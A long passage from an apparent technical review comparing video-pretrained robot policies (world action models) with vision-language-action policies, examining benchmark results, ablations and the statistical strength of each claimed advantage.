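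The "robot video" was also a mixture. Of its 14,640 hours, about 7,430 came from simulation, 6,500 mostly from real robots, 490 from hand-held grippers and 220 from people. Since LIBERO is also simulated, the simulated half may have helped more there than it would on a real robot. The team tested adapted models on three real two-armed tasks, including toasting bread, and reported average success of about 92%, but did not run the unadapted model on those tasks.

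This video included no motor commands, so the gain came from what the robot recordings show, not from the actions stored with them. To test the value of the actions separately, the Stanford team trained inverse dynamics models on simulated tasks, froze them, and paired each with a video model tuned to a new task. An inverse dynamics model trained only on successful demonstrations completed 21.5% of trials on four new tasks. The researchers then returned the simulator to moments from the demonstrations and recorded what happened when the robot moved differently. Adding these recordings to the training data raised success to 84.0%, although most of the alternative movements did not have to complete a task.

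This supports the claim that a robot can learn which commands produce which movements without performing useful tasks. It also suggests that demonstrations are a poor source of data for learning this, because they show only the actions a skilled operator chose. But the extra recordings helped substantially only when the inverse dynamics model received just the current image, the joint readings and the predicted video. When it also received the instruction and earlier images, they raised success only from 44.5% to 47.0%. The method is also much easier in a simulator, which can restore a scene any number of times, than on a real table, where somebody would have to put the objects back.

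## Direct comparisons of video-based and language-based policies

Several groups have evaluated video-based policies (WAMs) and language-based policies (VLAs) on the same robot tests. These tests don't compare general pre-training with robot-specific training, because both kinds of policy start from general pre-training and then learn from robot data. Better results from WAMs would suggest that video pre-training is better preparation for learning from robot data, but not that it can replace that data.

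Even when a video-based policy clearly wins, it is hard to attribute the win to video pre-training. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, point out that a typical WAM differs from a typical VLA in three ways. It starts from a different pre-trained model, it learns from robot recordings to predict future images as well as actions, and it may generate such images while it controls the robot. A developer could add future prediction to a VLA without any web video, so a performance gap between a WAM and a VLA may reflect how each uses its robot data. Careful comparisons are also scarce. *Rho* (2026), which presents a new VLA, cites this scarcity as one reason for building on a vision-language model.

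### mimic-video and its matched baseline

mimic-video compares its own policy with a VLA built specifically for the comparison. The policy starts from Cosmos-Predict2, the same video model as Cosmos Policy. mimic-video adapts this model to robot video, freezes it, and trains a separate action decoder on the model's internal features. By default, the video model makes a single pass over pure noise, so the robot never waits for a finished video. The VLA copies the general design of π0.5 but lacks its pre-training on many robots.

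| | mimic-video | VLA baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | Cosmos-Predict2, 2 billion parameters | PaliGemma, 3 billion parameters |
| What that model learns from robot data | To predict video | To predict actions |
| Action decoder | New, 500 million parameters | New, same design |
| Robot datasets | Same | Same |
| Cameras | One | One |
| Computation per training update | 3,800 trillion operations | 55 trillion operations |

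On three groups of LIBERO tasks, mimic-video succeeded in 93.9% of trials and the VLA in 85.9%. On SIMPLER-Bridge, another simulated benchmark, the success rates were 46.9% and 35.4%. The individual task scores are all multiples of 1/24, so each of the four tasks probably had 24 trials. If so, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, and the 11.5-point gap could be due to chance.

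The abstract of *mimic-video* reports ten times better sample efficiency. The developers measured this by training both decoders on 2%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the LIBERO demonstrations, each until it stopped improving. With 10% of the data, mimic-video matched the VLA's best success rate. With 2%, which is one demonstration per task, it still succeeded 77% of the time. But these percentages cover only the action decoder's data. The video model had presumably already adapted to video of all the demonstrations, and the VLA's language model had already trained on their actions. The experiment therefore shows that mimic-video needs much less data in one stage of training, but it is weaker evidence of how few robot recordings a developer could start with.

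The claim that mimic-video converges twice as fast refers to the number of training updates. Each of its updates takes about 69 times as much computation, so half as many updates still take about 35 times as much. Its developers describe this as a deliberate choice to use more computation in order to need less robot data, which makes sense for anyone who can rent processors more easily than hire robot operators.

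The real-robot test used two arms with 16-joint hands. In one task the robot put a measuring tape in a box and moved the box to a conveyor belt, and in the other it moved a package to the belt. The action decoder learned from about two hours of demonstrations for the tape task and an hour and a half for the package task, but the video model had also been adapted to a broader 200-hour collection.

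| Policy | Cameras | Tape | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| mimic-video | One | 72.2% | 92.6% |
| VLA baseline | One | 22.2% | 60.7% |
| Small policy for a single task | One | 11.0% | 30.0% |
| Small policy for a single task | One, plus wrist cameras | 42.6% | 74.1% |

With 54 trials per task, the tape scores correspond to 39 successes for mimic-video and 12 for the VLA, which is far beyond chance. (No whole number of successes in 54 trials gives 60.7%, so the VLA's package score probably comes from a different number of trials.)

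The last two rows show how much a single camera limits a policy when the robot's hands block the view. Wrist cameras raised the small policy's score on the tape task from 11% to 43%. VLAs commonly use several cameras, but the developers restricted theirs to one because the video model accepts only one. This restriction makes the test a fairer comparison of pre-training but less useful to someone choosing a policy.

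The choice of PaliGemma matters too. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports experiments that changed only the weights of a VLA's vision-language model and kept the action network, data and training budget the same. Better weights raised success by 7.6 to 21.4 points. A better vision-language model might therefore have closed the 8-point gap between mimic-video and its baseline on LIBERO, but the 50-point gap on the tape task would be much harder to explain that way.

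### DreamZero on unfamiliar tasks

mimic-video learned a few tasks and repeated them. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, tested whether a WAM also does better on tasks it has never practised. Their model, NVIDIA's DreamZero, has 14 billion parameters, starts from the video generator Wan2.1, and predicts video and actions together.

The researchers collected about 500 hours of teleoperation data on an AgiBot robot with two arms and a wheeled base, working in 22 places that included homes, supermarkets and offices. Operators stopped recording a task once it appeared in 50 episodes and had to think of new ones, so the data contains many tasks and few repetitions. This variety suited the researchers' test, because they suspected that a policy that learns only actions would struggle to learn from such scattered examples how objects move.

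One comparison tested DreamZero against π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, a VLA from NVIDIA. Each VLA came in two versions. One started from an image-and-text model with no robot training, and the other from the published weights, which had already been trained on thousands of hours of data from various robots. All the models then trained on the same 500 hours of robot data, with the same number of updates and examples per update. The VLAs without earlier robot training therefore used the same robot data as DreamZero, while those with published weights used much more.

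| Policy | Robot data | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 500 hours | 62.2% | 39.5% |
| Best VLA with published weights | 500 hours, plus thousands from other robots | 27.4% | 16.3% |
| VLAs without earlier robot training | 500 hours | Near 0% | Below 1% |

The scores measure task progress over 80 trials per policy in each column. Every trial used a new location and new objects. The unfamiliar tasks included ironing, untying shoelaces and shaking hands. The VLAs with published weights often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earned partial credit without completing the task.

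DreamZero's lead over VLAs trained on more robot data is the best evidence in this section for video pre-training, because the robot data can't easily explain it. A second test, on a Franka arm, provides weaker evidence. DreamZero, trained only on DROID, completed 9 of 40 trials (22.5%) with verbs absent from that dataset, compared with 5 of 40 (12.5%) for GR00T N1.6 and 3 of 40 (7.5%) for π0.5. Its lead over either model is not clearly beyond chance.

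The scores near zero are harder to interpret. A policy that fails at almost everything, including picking up fruit, may have had an unsuitable training recipe. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports competitive results from a VLA that also had no earlier robot training, built on a four-billion-parameter vision-language model. That VLA was tested in simulation, however, after training on data from the same benchmarks. The policies compared with DreamZero had to learn from recordings with little repetition and then work in a different city or region from where the recordings were made. The two results are compatible if a VLA can learn a task from many similar demonstrations but needs broad robot data before it can cope with new places.

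Model size explains part of DreamZero's lead, but probably not all of it. In a shorter training run on easy pick-and-place tasks, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 50% and a 5-billion-parameter version scored 21%. VLAs of both sizes scored zero and often hovered near the object without touching it. Each policy received the same number of updates in these runs, but an update can take far more computation for a video model, as the figures for mimic-video show. Nobody has trained a VLA with as much computation as DreamZero.

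The advantage also shrank when the robot data covered the task. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned all the policies on 12 to 40 hours of data for each of three tasks. DreamZero was clearly ahead at packing fruit, but about level with the best VLA at folding shirts and clearing tables. Ten trials per task are too few to measure small differences. Still, the pattern resembles 1X's finding that human video helped NEO mostly where its robot data was missing.

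### Minutes of video and a new robot

DreamZero can also learn from recordings without action data, by predicting the video alone. Ye and colleagues recorded nine of the unfamiliar tasks again, eight times each. One set (12 minutes) shows people doing the tasks, and another (20 minutes) shows YAM, a different two-armed robot. They then continued training DreamZero on an equal mix of the new video and its original data.

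| Additional video | Task progress | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 7.6 |
| 12 minutes of people | 54.3% | 10.4 |
| 20 minutes of YAM | 55.4% | 9.5 |

The abstract gives a relative improvement of over 42%, but the exact figures are 41.8% with the human video and 44.6% with the robot video, or 16 and 17 points in absolute terms. If the trials are independent, the standard error of each difference is 12 to 13 points, so each 95% confidence interval extends about 25 points either way and includes zero. Comparing trials with the same tasks and starting positions could narrow the intervals, but more trials are needed.

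The comparison also has no version of DreamZero trained for the extra 10,000 steps without new video, so some of the gain may come from longer training. The twelve minutes of footage show the tested tasks, including those involving ironing and shoelaces, so the robot is learning from demonstrations. That is useful, but it doesn't follow that twelve minutes of unrelated video would help.

In another experiment, the researchers adapted DreamZero to the YAM robot itself, using 30 minutes of "play data" from 55 recordings of 11 tasks. The robot could then follow instructions to pick up and place objects absent from those recordings, such as a pumpkin, a teddy bear and a paper bag. The researchers suggest that the model only had to learn which commands produce the movements it could already predict. That fits the argument for separating forecasts from inverse dynamics, but the similarity between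 YAM and the AgiBot robot, which both have two arms with simple grippers, may also have helped.

Both experiments are evidence that a WAM can learn from a little new data, but neither included a VLA, so they don't show whether a VLA trained on the same 500 hours would adapt more slowly. Kareer and colleagues improved π0.5, a VLA, with only three to five hours of human video per task, although they needed hand tracking to supply the actions.

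### Giving both families the same human video

*EgoStudy* comes closest to a controlled comparison of how the two families use additional data. Its VLA starts from the 4-billion-parameter vision-language model Qwen3-VL, and its WAM starts from the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. Both predict the same description of wrist and fingertip movements and are trained with the same number of updates and examples per update. *EgoStudy* keeps about 350 hours of robot data fixed and varies the amount of first-person human video from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours.

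Human video always supplied three quarters of the training examples, so with 1% of that video the policies trained repeatedly on the same 18 hours or so. The experiment therefore measures the value of more varied human video without changing how often the policies train on robot data. After pre-training, the researchers fine-tuned the policies on demonstrations from RoboCasa-GR1, a simulated kitchen benchmark, and tested them there on 24 tasks, with ten trials per task.

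| Policy | Success with 1% of the human video | Success with 100% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA | 38.3% (92 of 240) | 43.8% (105 of 240) | 5.4 points |
| WAM | 39.6% (95 of 240) | 45.4% (109 of 240) | 5.8 points |

The standard error of a difference between two success rates p and q, each from n independent trials, is:

√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

The standard error of the VLA's gain is √(0.383 × 0.617/240 + 0.438 × 0.562/240), or 4.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 14 points. The WAM's interval is almost the same. Even with the two families pooled, the gain is 5.6 points with a margin of error of about 6. The success rates alone therefore don't establish that the extra human video helped either policy.

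The difference between the families is even smaller. With all the human video, the WAM completed four more trials out of 240 than the VLA. If that 1.7-percentage-point lead were real, the researchers would need about 14,000 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Prediction errors are clearer evidence, because the researchers repeated the training three times and could measure error on many recordings. As human video increased from 1% to 100%, the error in predicting where the robot's wrists would move fell by 20% for the VLA and 19% for the WAM on recordings of a real two-armed robot. On the simulated kitchen data, it fell by 15% for the VLA and 10% for the WAM. The WAM had lower errors overall, but the VLA improved more. The researchers conclude that WAMs do better when human video is scarce and that VLAs gain more as it grows, but the success rates don't support the second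 conclusion, because the WAM's gain was slightly larger.

Errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not consistently decrease in either family. The researchers suspect that tracking errors in the human video hide small finger movements, and that people and robots adjust their grip differently during contact. This would make such video less useful for delicate work. EgoScale did improve performance on tasks that need nimble fingers, but it used more than ten times as much human video and some carefully matched robot data.

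The two policies also responded differently to a change of pre-trained model. The VLA improved by about the same amount with the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL as with the four-billion version. When the researchers replaced the WAM's 14-billion-parameter model, Wan2.1, with the five-billion-parameter Wan2.2, the WAM struggled to benefit from additional human video. DreamZero also did much worse with a smaller video model. Wan2.2 differs from Wan2.1 in more than size, so the effect of size alone is unclear. Still, a developer who can run only a small model has less reason to expect an advantage from video.

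That dependence makes the unequal model sizes in the main comparison a serious limitation. The WAM had three and a half times as many parameters as the VLA and performed about as well. The researchers also spread the training examples across each complete action. In a separate test, this gave the WAM lower errors, while the VLA did better with examples at fixed intervals. The difference in size and the choice of examples may both have favoured the WAM, though correcting them might change the result too little for the test to detect.

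*EgoStudy* offers a possible reason why the VLA's errors fell faster. As the amount of human video increased, the VLA's internal features for human and robot images moved closer together, while the WAM's did not. A policy that outputs only movements can ignore whether an image shows a hand or a gripper, but a model that predicts the next image has to distinguish them to draw the right one. The feature maps don't prove that this caused the difference in errors. If it did, training a policy to predict pixels would have a drawback as well as a benefit, and LeCun's proposal to predict features instead would look more attractive.

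### Comparisons under disturbance

A larger set of results comes from running published policies on the same benchmark. LIBERO-Plus changes the lighting, camera position, background, instruction or other features of the LIBERO tasks to test how well a policy handles conditions absent from its training. Zhang, Li and colleagues at Huawei (2026) used it to compare video-based policies with VLAs in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*. The video-based Cosmos Policy succeeded in 82.2% of trials, with no robot training beyond the benchmark's own demonstrations. They found that VLAs such as π0.5 could match or beat this, but usually after training on much more varied robot data.

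*Flex-π* (2026) reports a similar result for another pair of policies. In its tests of two-armed manipulation, Flex-π, a WAM, performed about as well as a VLA pre-trained on about 38,100 hours of data, 76 times as much as Flex-π. Without that data, the VLA scored 78.3% on LIBERO-Plus, 10.3 points below Flex-π. Together with DreamZero, these results suggest that video pre-training can partly replace robot pre-training, and that a VLA can close the gap with enough robot data.

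Comparisons between papers are unreliable. *ResWAM* (2026) gives Cosmos Policy a score of 71.5% on LIBERO-Plus, almost 11 points below the Huawei figure for the same model. This difference is as large as many of the gaps between policy families. Using a video model also doesn't guarantee robustness. *Faster-WAM* (2026) collects figures from other papers in which π0.5 scores 85.7% and LingBot-VA scores 69.5%, although LingBot-VA combines a video generator with about 16,000 hours of robot data. When the camera moved, π0.5 succeeded 75% of the time and LingBot-VA 41%.

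Yu and colleagues tried to remove one of the differences that confound these comparisons by giving several kinds of pre-trained model the same extra training task. While learning actions, each policy also learned to predict features of what the recording showed next. The prediction network was used only during training, so none of the policies generated images while controlling the robot. A policy built on a vision-language model succeeded in 81.1% of 1,506 altered LIBERO tasks, and one built on an image generator succeeded in 80.0%. The 1.1-point difference is within the margin of error of about 3 points.

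A vision-language model can do as well as an image generator when both learn to predict the future from robot data. However, the image generator had learned mostly from still images, and a version with the video generator Wan2.2 reached only 64.5%. Yu and colleagues warn that the policies also differ in architecture, so the results don't isolate the effect of pre-training. Their experiment is evidence that a model doesn't have to be generative to benefit from predicting what happens next, but it doesn't show that video is worse preparation.

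### The RoboLab-120 leaderboard

Companies often support their claims with RoboLab-120, a public ranking of robot policies. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) introduced the underlying benchmark to analyse general-purpose policies in detailed simulation. NVIDIA's code repository for the benchmark lists 120 new tasks, including stacking, rearranging objects and using tools, and includes software that checks whether each attempt succeeded.

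In November, Runway published a list of four policies from the ranking. Its own Praxis-1 came first with 46.2%, followed by FLUX 3 Action, Cosmos3 Nano and finally π0.5, which scored 28.0%. The three leaders in that list are WAMs and π0.5 is a VLA, so it looks like a victory for video. The full leaderboard, as NVIDIA showed it on 5 December, looks different:

| Rank | Policy | Type | Parameters | Success |
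|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AMP1 | Agentic language model | Not given | 86.0% |
| 2 | SenseNova-RoboRSI | Agentic language model | Not given | 57.1% |
| 4 | BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 8 billion | 49.2% |
| 5 | Praxis-1 | WAM | 27.3 billion | 46.2% |
| 6 | FLUX 3 Action | WAM | 7 billion | 42.9% |
| 7 | HiDream-O1-Embodied | VLA | 6 billion | 39.9% |
| 8 | Cosmos3 Nano | WAM | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| 11 | π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |
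| 12 | DreamZero | WAM | 14 billion | 25.7% |
| 15 | GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 3 billion | 7.2% |

A VLA now ranks above Praxis-1, though Runway still has the best policy that NVIDIA labels a WAM. The best policy overall, by a wide margin, is neither a VLA nor a WAM but "agentic", which usually means that a language model plans the task and directs other software as the robot works. Planning helps on RoboLab-120 because many of its tasks require a policy to count objects, interpret a spatial description or combine several conditions. NVIDIA has paused submissions while it revises the process, so the rankings may not change for a while.

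Some of the differences between policies are small enough to be due to chance. Most policies had 1,200 trials, ten per task, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points on the difference between two of them. BiMind leads Praxis-1 by 2.9 points, and Praxis-1 leads FLUX 3 Action by 3.3, both within that margin. Praxis-1's 18-point lead over π0.5 is too large to be due to chance. NVIDIA warns that most published benchmarks use too few trials to separate two policies, and this benchmark is unusually large by that standard.

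More trials wouldn't show what caused a lead. Praxis-1 has eight times as many parameters as π0.5 and is more than a year newer. The policies were also trained on different robot data, and some take depth measurements as well as ordinary images. Scores vary more within each family than between the two, ranging from 3.4% to 49.2% among the VLAs and from 22.9% to 46.2% among the WAMs.

FLUX 3 Action shows how many differences there are between entries. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), the company pre-trained the underlying model on images and audio as well as video, trained it further on video and actions together, and then adapted it to the target robot, so its score reflects all of these stages. The model does weaken the practical objection that WAMs are slow. The Huawei study found that every WAM it tested took at least 4.8 times as long as π0.5 to make one prediction.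 A version of FLUX 3 Action with only one denoising step takes less computing time than π0.5 for each second of movement, and still succeeds in about 38% of trials.

The scores by task category also fit poorly with the idea that video models win because they understand physics. Cosmos3 Nano beats π0.5 by 15 points on tasks that involve counting or spatial relations between objects. On tasks that require the robot to stack or turn objects or work out how to use them, it leads by only about 5 points, which could be chance. Praxis-1 leads π0.5 by 14 to 18 points in every category, so the pattern isn't common to all WAMs.

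DreamZero beat π0.5 in its developers' own tests but ranks just below it here, and the difference could be due to chance. A June 2026 commentary, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, found that no policy led every leaderboard. It attributed π0.5's lasting strength partly to tens of thousands of hours of good robot data, which many newer competitors had not yet collected.

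Cosmos3 Nano is the clearest reason not to read the ranking as a test of video pre-training. According to NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, Cosmos 3 was trained on 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million action samples from object handling, driving and other activities. NVIDIA compared two starting points for the same policy, and the version without the additional action training scored 28.1% on RoboLab, almost exactly the score of the VLA π0.5. Cosmos3 Nano's lead over π0.5 appeared only after the video model had also learned from actions.

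## Ablations and diagnostic tests of what the video model contributes

Comparing finished policies shows which one works better but rarely why. An ablation tests one possible reason at a time by removing or replacing one part of a system, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how much performance falls. If a robot puts the cup in the box in 90% of trials with a part and 60% without it, the part adds 30 percentage points on that task, though it may add more or less on another. If two parts do the same job, removing only one at a time can make both look useless.

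A video model could help a robot through its pre-training, the task of predicting robot video, and forecasts at run time. These are also the three differences Yu and colleagues listed between WAMs and VLAs. Existing ablations measure the effects of video prediction and run-time forecasts much better than the effect of pre-training.

### Predicting the future while acting

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, tested whether a robot needs a forecast at run time or only needs to have learned to make one. Their model joins the five-billion-parameter Wan2.2 to an action network with one billion parameters, and trains both with the loss:

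L = L(action) + λ L(video)

Both terms are flow-matching losses, and λ sets the weight of video prediction. During training, the action network can read the video model's features for the current image but not for future frames. The model can therefore skip the future frames at run time and process the current image once. Yuan and colleagues compared this design with two versions that forecast at run time and one that never learned to predict robot video.

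| Version | Predicts video in training | Forecasts at run time | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions together | Yes | Yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first, then actions | Yes | Yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video prediction | No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

In Fast-WAM's ablations, skipping video generation at run time made almost no difference to task success, but removing video prediction from training roughly doubled the failure rate on RoboTwin. On a real robot folding towels, the version trained without video prediction succeeded only 10% of the time. Fast-WAM takes 190 milliseconds per action chunk, compared with 810 for the version that generates video first.

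All four versions start from Wan2.2's web-trained weights, so the 8-point loss on RoboTwin measures the value of predicting robot video, not the value of pre-training on web video. The same is true of the similar loss in Cosmos Policy's test. Much of the 83.8% scored by the version without video prediction may come from Wan2.2's pre-training, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this by training a version from random weights.

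The averages also hide large differences between tasks, and generating video appears to help on some and hurt on others. In ordinary RoboTwin scenes, Fast-WAM opened a microwave in 62% of trials, while the version that generates video and actions together did so in 3%. But Fast-WAM placed a computer mouse on a pad in 83% of trials, compared with 96% for the other version.

### Unfamiliar tasks and scenes

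In those benchmarks, the robot trained on the same tasks it later performed. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, repeated the comparison under harder conditions. They kept Fast-WAM's architecture, data and training budget, and changed only whether the action network could read the future frames.

| Test | With a forecast | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
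| The same tasks with disturbances (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Only ten demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| Tasks absent from training | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| The same, after training on video of them without actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

The first row reproduces Yuan and colleagues' result, and the others show its limits. The last row is the most relevant to learning from video. Zhou and colleagues left one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks out of the action training, but trained the video model on recordings of those tasks with the actions removed. The policy with a forecast could then do most of the new tasks, while the policy without one could do hardly any. A robot that can already control its arm can therefore learn a new task from video alone, provided the action network receives the forecast. However, the recordings showed the same simulated robot, so this was far easier than learning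 from video of people.

The policy needs very little of the forecast. It normally removes noise from the future frames in ten passes. When the researchers stopped it after the first pass, with the future frames still pure noise, it kept nearly all the benefit of forecasting. On one group of LIBERO tasks with disturbances, that single pass raised the score by 26 points compared with no forecast. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points in any of the four tests.

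The flow-matching loss helps explain why one pass can be enough. At the first step, the network receives only noise ε and the condition c, which here includes the current image and the instruction. The output that minimises the average squared error is then:

v = E[z | c] − ε

E[z | c] is the average of all the clips z that could follow. Estimating it already requires predicting roughly where the hand and the cup will go. Later passes turn the average into one sharp video, which the action network may not need.

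Zhou and colleagues built Simple-WAM, a policy that makes only this first pass and is trained on pure noise half the time. It succeeded in 79.5% of LIBERO-Plus trials, more than the policy with the full forecast, and took 75 milliseconds per chunk instead of 287. On a real two-armed robot, training on video without actions raised Simple-WAM's success at storing objects in a given order from 2% to 88%. The policy without a forecast reached 10% with the same video.

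An average is less useful when the possible futures differ a lot. If a hand might take a cup by the handle or the rim, the average clip is a blur of both grasps. This may explain why *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark et al., 2026) reached a different conclusion about starting from random noise. It found that the resulting features fit varied data like DROID poorly, because random noise in training has no connection to the operator's movement.

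Their model, iWAM, creates that connection with a flow map, which learns to jump between two noise levels, t and s, in one step:

zₛ = zₜ + (s − t) u(zₜ, t, s)

Here u is the average direction between the two levels. During training, the model takes the real future from a recording and jumps back to the noise that would have produced it. It then makes one pass from that noise, and the action network learns from the resulting features. A recording of a handle grasp is therefore paired with noise that leads to a handle grasp. At run time, the model draws noise at random, which in effect picks one possible future without generating it. In simulation, iWAM came close to the success rate of a policy that generates the whole future, and took about a sixth of the time.

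Kapoor and colleagues also found a much larger drop in success without a forecast. They trained both designs on DROID and tested them on tasks and scenes absent from it. In simulation, the policy with a full forecast succeeded 96.7% of the time and the Fast-WAM design 9.2%. On a real arm, the rates were 80% and 13% (60 trials each). The Fast-WAM design often handled the wrong object or stopped after a missed grasp. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of altered LIBERO tasks, the gap was only 3 to 7 points. DROID covers far more objects and scenes than LIBERO, and a video model trained on it could predict plausible futures even in new places, so the forecast could help more.

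### The size of the action module

*Faster-WAM* shrinks the action network, which turns the video model's features into commands, to a single layer. Like Fast-WAM, it builds on Wan2.2 and makes no forecast at run time. In designs like Fast-WAM's, each action layer takes input from one video layer, so a shallow action network would use only part of the video model. Faster-WAM's single layer instead takes input from a weighted mixture of all 30 video layers. Learning the mixture adds only 720 parameters.

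| | Fast-WAM | Faster-WAM |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 97.6% | 98.3% |
| RoboTwin | 91.8% | 90.5% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 51.5% | 78.3% |
| LIBERO-Plus, camera moved | 16.4% | 76.5% |
| Computing time per chunk (LIBERO) | 196 ms | 52 ms |

On a real Franka arm, the two policies scored 80% and 81% over 80 trials each. The experiment shows that one layer can be enough, but not that it is the best depth, because the researchers did not search for the best depth. The video model also learned from the action loss, so it may have learned to do some of the action selection.

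Faster-WAM makes no forecast at run time, yet it handles disturbances almost as well as Simple-WAM, so part of Fast-WAM's weakness must lie in its action network. The researchers suspect that a large action network memorises the few robot demonstrations it sees. They also found that performance under disturbance improved substantially when the action network received the instruction and joint readings only through the video model. But a smaller action network would probably not close the 64-point gap in learning a new task from video without actions, because it would still have no forecast of that task to follow.

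### Pixels, visual features or motion

If the main benefit on familiar tasks comes from the training signal, what the model learns to predict matters. In *EgoWAM*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same small policy with different prediction targets on the same mixture of robot demonstrations and first-person human video. The policy used its prediction network only during training, so any difference in performance on the robot came from how training on each target changed the rest of the policy.

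The first target was a future image, compressed by a video autoencoder. The second was the features of that image according to DINO, the image encoder that Rhoda used to judge its video. The third was the motion of points in three dimensions:

F = X(later) − X(now)

Measuring both positions relative to the camera's starting position removes the effect of the wearer's head movements, as in EgoScale's wrist labels. If a person or a gripper lifts a cup ten centimetres, F is ten centimetres upwards, whatever the cup's colour.

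Li and colleagues ran 1,800 trials on a real two-armed robot, which had to put a cup on a saucer, fold a T-shirt and pack a grocery bag. Predicting pixels helped little. Predicting DINO features worked best with new objects and scenes, improving results by up to four times, while predicting motion worked best in familiar conditions, with gains of 20% to 30%. On the cup task in familiar conditions, policies that predicted pixels succeeded in 45% to 50% of trials, and those that predicted features or motion succeeded in 70% to 90%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the difference between 50% and 90% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 50% and 70% could be.

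The advantage of DINO features over pixels fits LeCun's argument for predicting features, and *EgoStudy*'s finding that a WAM that predicts video keeps its features for human and robot images separate. But Dyna found that adding video prediction lowered action error on every robot task it tested. Predicting pixels can therefore help a large model trained on a lot of video, even if other targets work better in a small one.

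One version used a pre-trained video generator as its prediction network. With robot data alone, it produced sharp images of a grocery bag that was already open, although the robot had not touched it. The policy then tended to skip opening the bag. A prediction network trained from scratch produced blurrier images but showed the bag closed, and the robot opened it more reliably. Li and colleagues attribute the error to the generator's general knowledge, since bags in ordinary pictures are usually open. Adding human video of the task corrected it. This is a clear case of web pre-training doing harm, but the generator served only as an extra training target, so the experiment doesn't test a policy built on a video model, as DreamZero is.

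Without a prediction target, the policy learned from human video only by copying hand movements, and on the cup and T-shirt tasks it did worse than a policy trained on robot data alone. The human data helped on the cup task when people deliberately copied the robot's viewpoint and grip. A prediction target therefore matters most for video recorded without robots in mind, which includes nearly all web video.

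Motion is the hardest of the three targets to obtain from web video, though. The researchers used glasses that track their own position. When software estimated the camera's movement from the images alone, it recovered rotation well, but its average position error over one second was 1.8 cm, while the head had moved only 2.5 cm.

*FloMo* (2026) also reports that predicting motion alone works better on real robots than predicting video or predicting both. Adding video prediction interfered with learning actions. Unlike Li and colleagues' policies, the *FloMo* policy could also use movements that appeared only in the human data.

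### Pre-trained models and models trained from scratch

*SUAVE* (Syed, Mercat and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing pre-training itself. Its eight-billion-parameter model represents text, images and actions as symbols in one vocabulary, and learns to fill in symbols hidden during training. The model acts as a world model when it fills in future images and as a policy when it fills in actions. Human video fits the same format, with the missing actions left out of the loss.

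The researchers trained three versions on 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks: picking out a named vegetable, straightening a pair of shoes and sweeping up debris. The first version had no earlier robot or video training. The second had already learned from DROID's robot video and actions, and the third from an equal mix of DROID and short clips of people handling objects. A reviewer who didn't know which version was running scored each trial from 0 to 1 for progress, speed and care. The changed conditions were extra clutter, an unfamiliar shoe or different lighting, depending on the task.

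| Training before the demonstrations | Ordinary conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Robot video with actions | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| The same, plus human video | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Pre-training more than doubled the score in ordinary conditions and more than tripled it in changed ones, but nearly all of the gain came from robot recordings that included actions. The extra gain from human video was too small to distinguish from chance. The abstract credits the improvement to robot and human video together, so readers could easily mistake the result for evidence about human video. The version trained "from scratch" started from a model already trained on text and images.

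In a further simulation test, the benefit of pre-training depended on the choice of robot data. On the long LIBERO tasks, SUAVE succeeded 87.7% of the time without pre-training and 87.2% after pre-training on DROID, a dataset of real-robot recordings. After pre-training on 90 other LIBERO tasks, it succeeded 93.6% of the time. Adding human video raised this to 94.5%, a difference again within the margin of error. DROID probably helped on the real arm but not in simulation because its recordings look more like the real-arm test than like LIBERO.

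With moving objects, SUAVE's design seems to matter more than its pre-training. On DOMINO, a simulated benchmark that tests how robots handle moving objects, SUAVE scored highest, at 18.7%, when objects moved at a constant speed. The version of SUAVE without pre-training came second, and π0.5 scored 6.2% after training on the same demonstrations. Both versions of SUAVE predict an image of the near future before they choose an action, which is an advantage when the target is moving.

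### Wrong forecasts

A video model's forecasts can guide a robot only if they are accurate. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained video models on simulated balls that moved and collided, to test whether the models learned physical laws. The models predicted accurately in conditions like those in training but failed outside that range, where they tended to imitate the most similar training example instead of applying a general rule. In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025), Motamed and colleagues introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated videos with films of real physical events. The generators of the time did poorly, and the visual realism of their videos was unrelated to how well they followed physics.

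Those generators are now old, but newer ones still make mistakes that matter to a robot. In *Video Prediction Policy 2* (VPP2), Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) report that existing WAMs often predict the wrong motion in open-ended scenes, which leads to wrong actions. One reason they give is that developers train video generators mainly to produce attractive footage. The other, which comes from earlier work by Mishra and colleagues, is that adding actions to a video model can damage its ability to generalise. VPP2's own experiments don't isolate this second effect.

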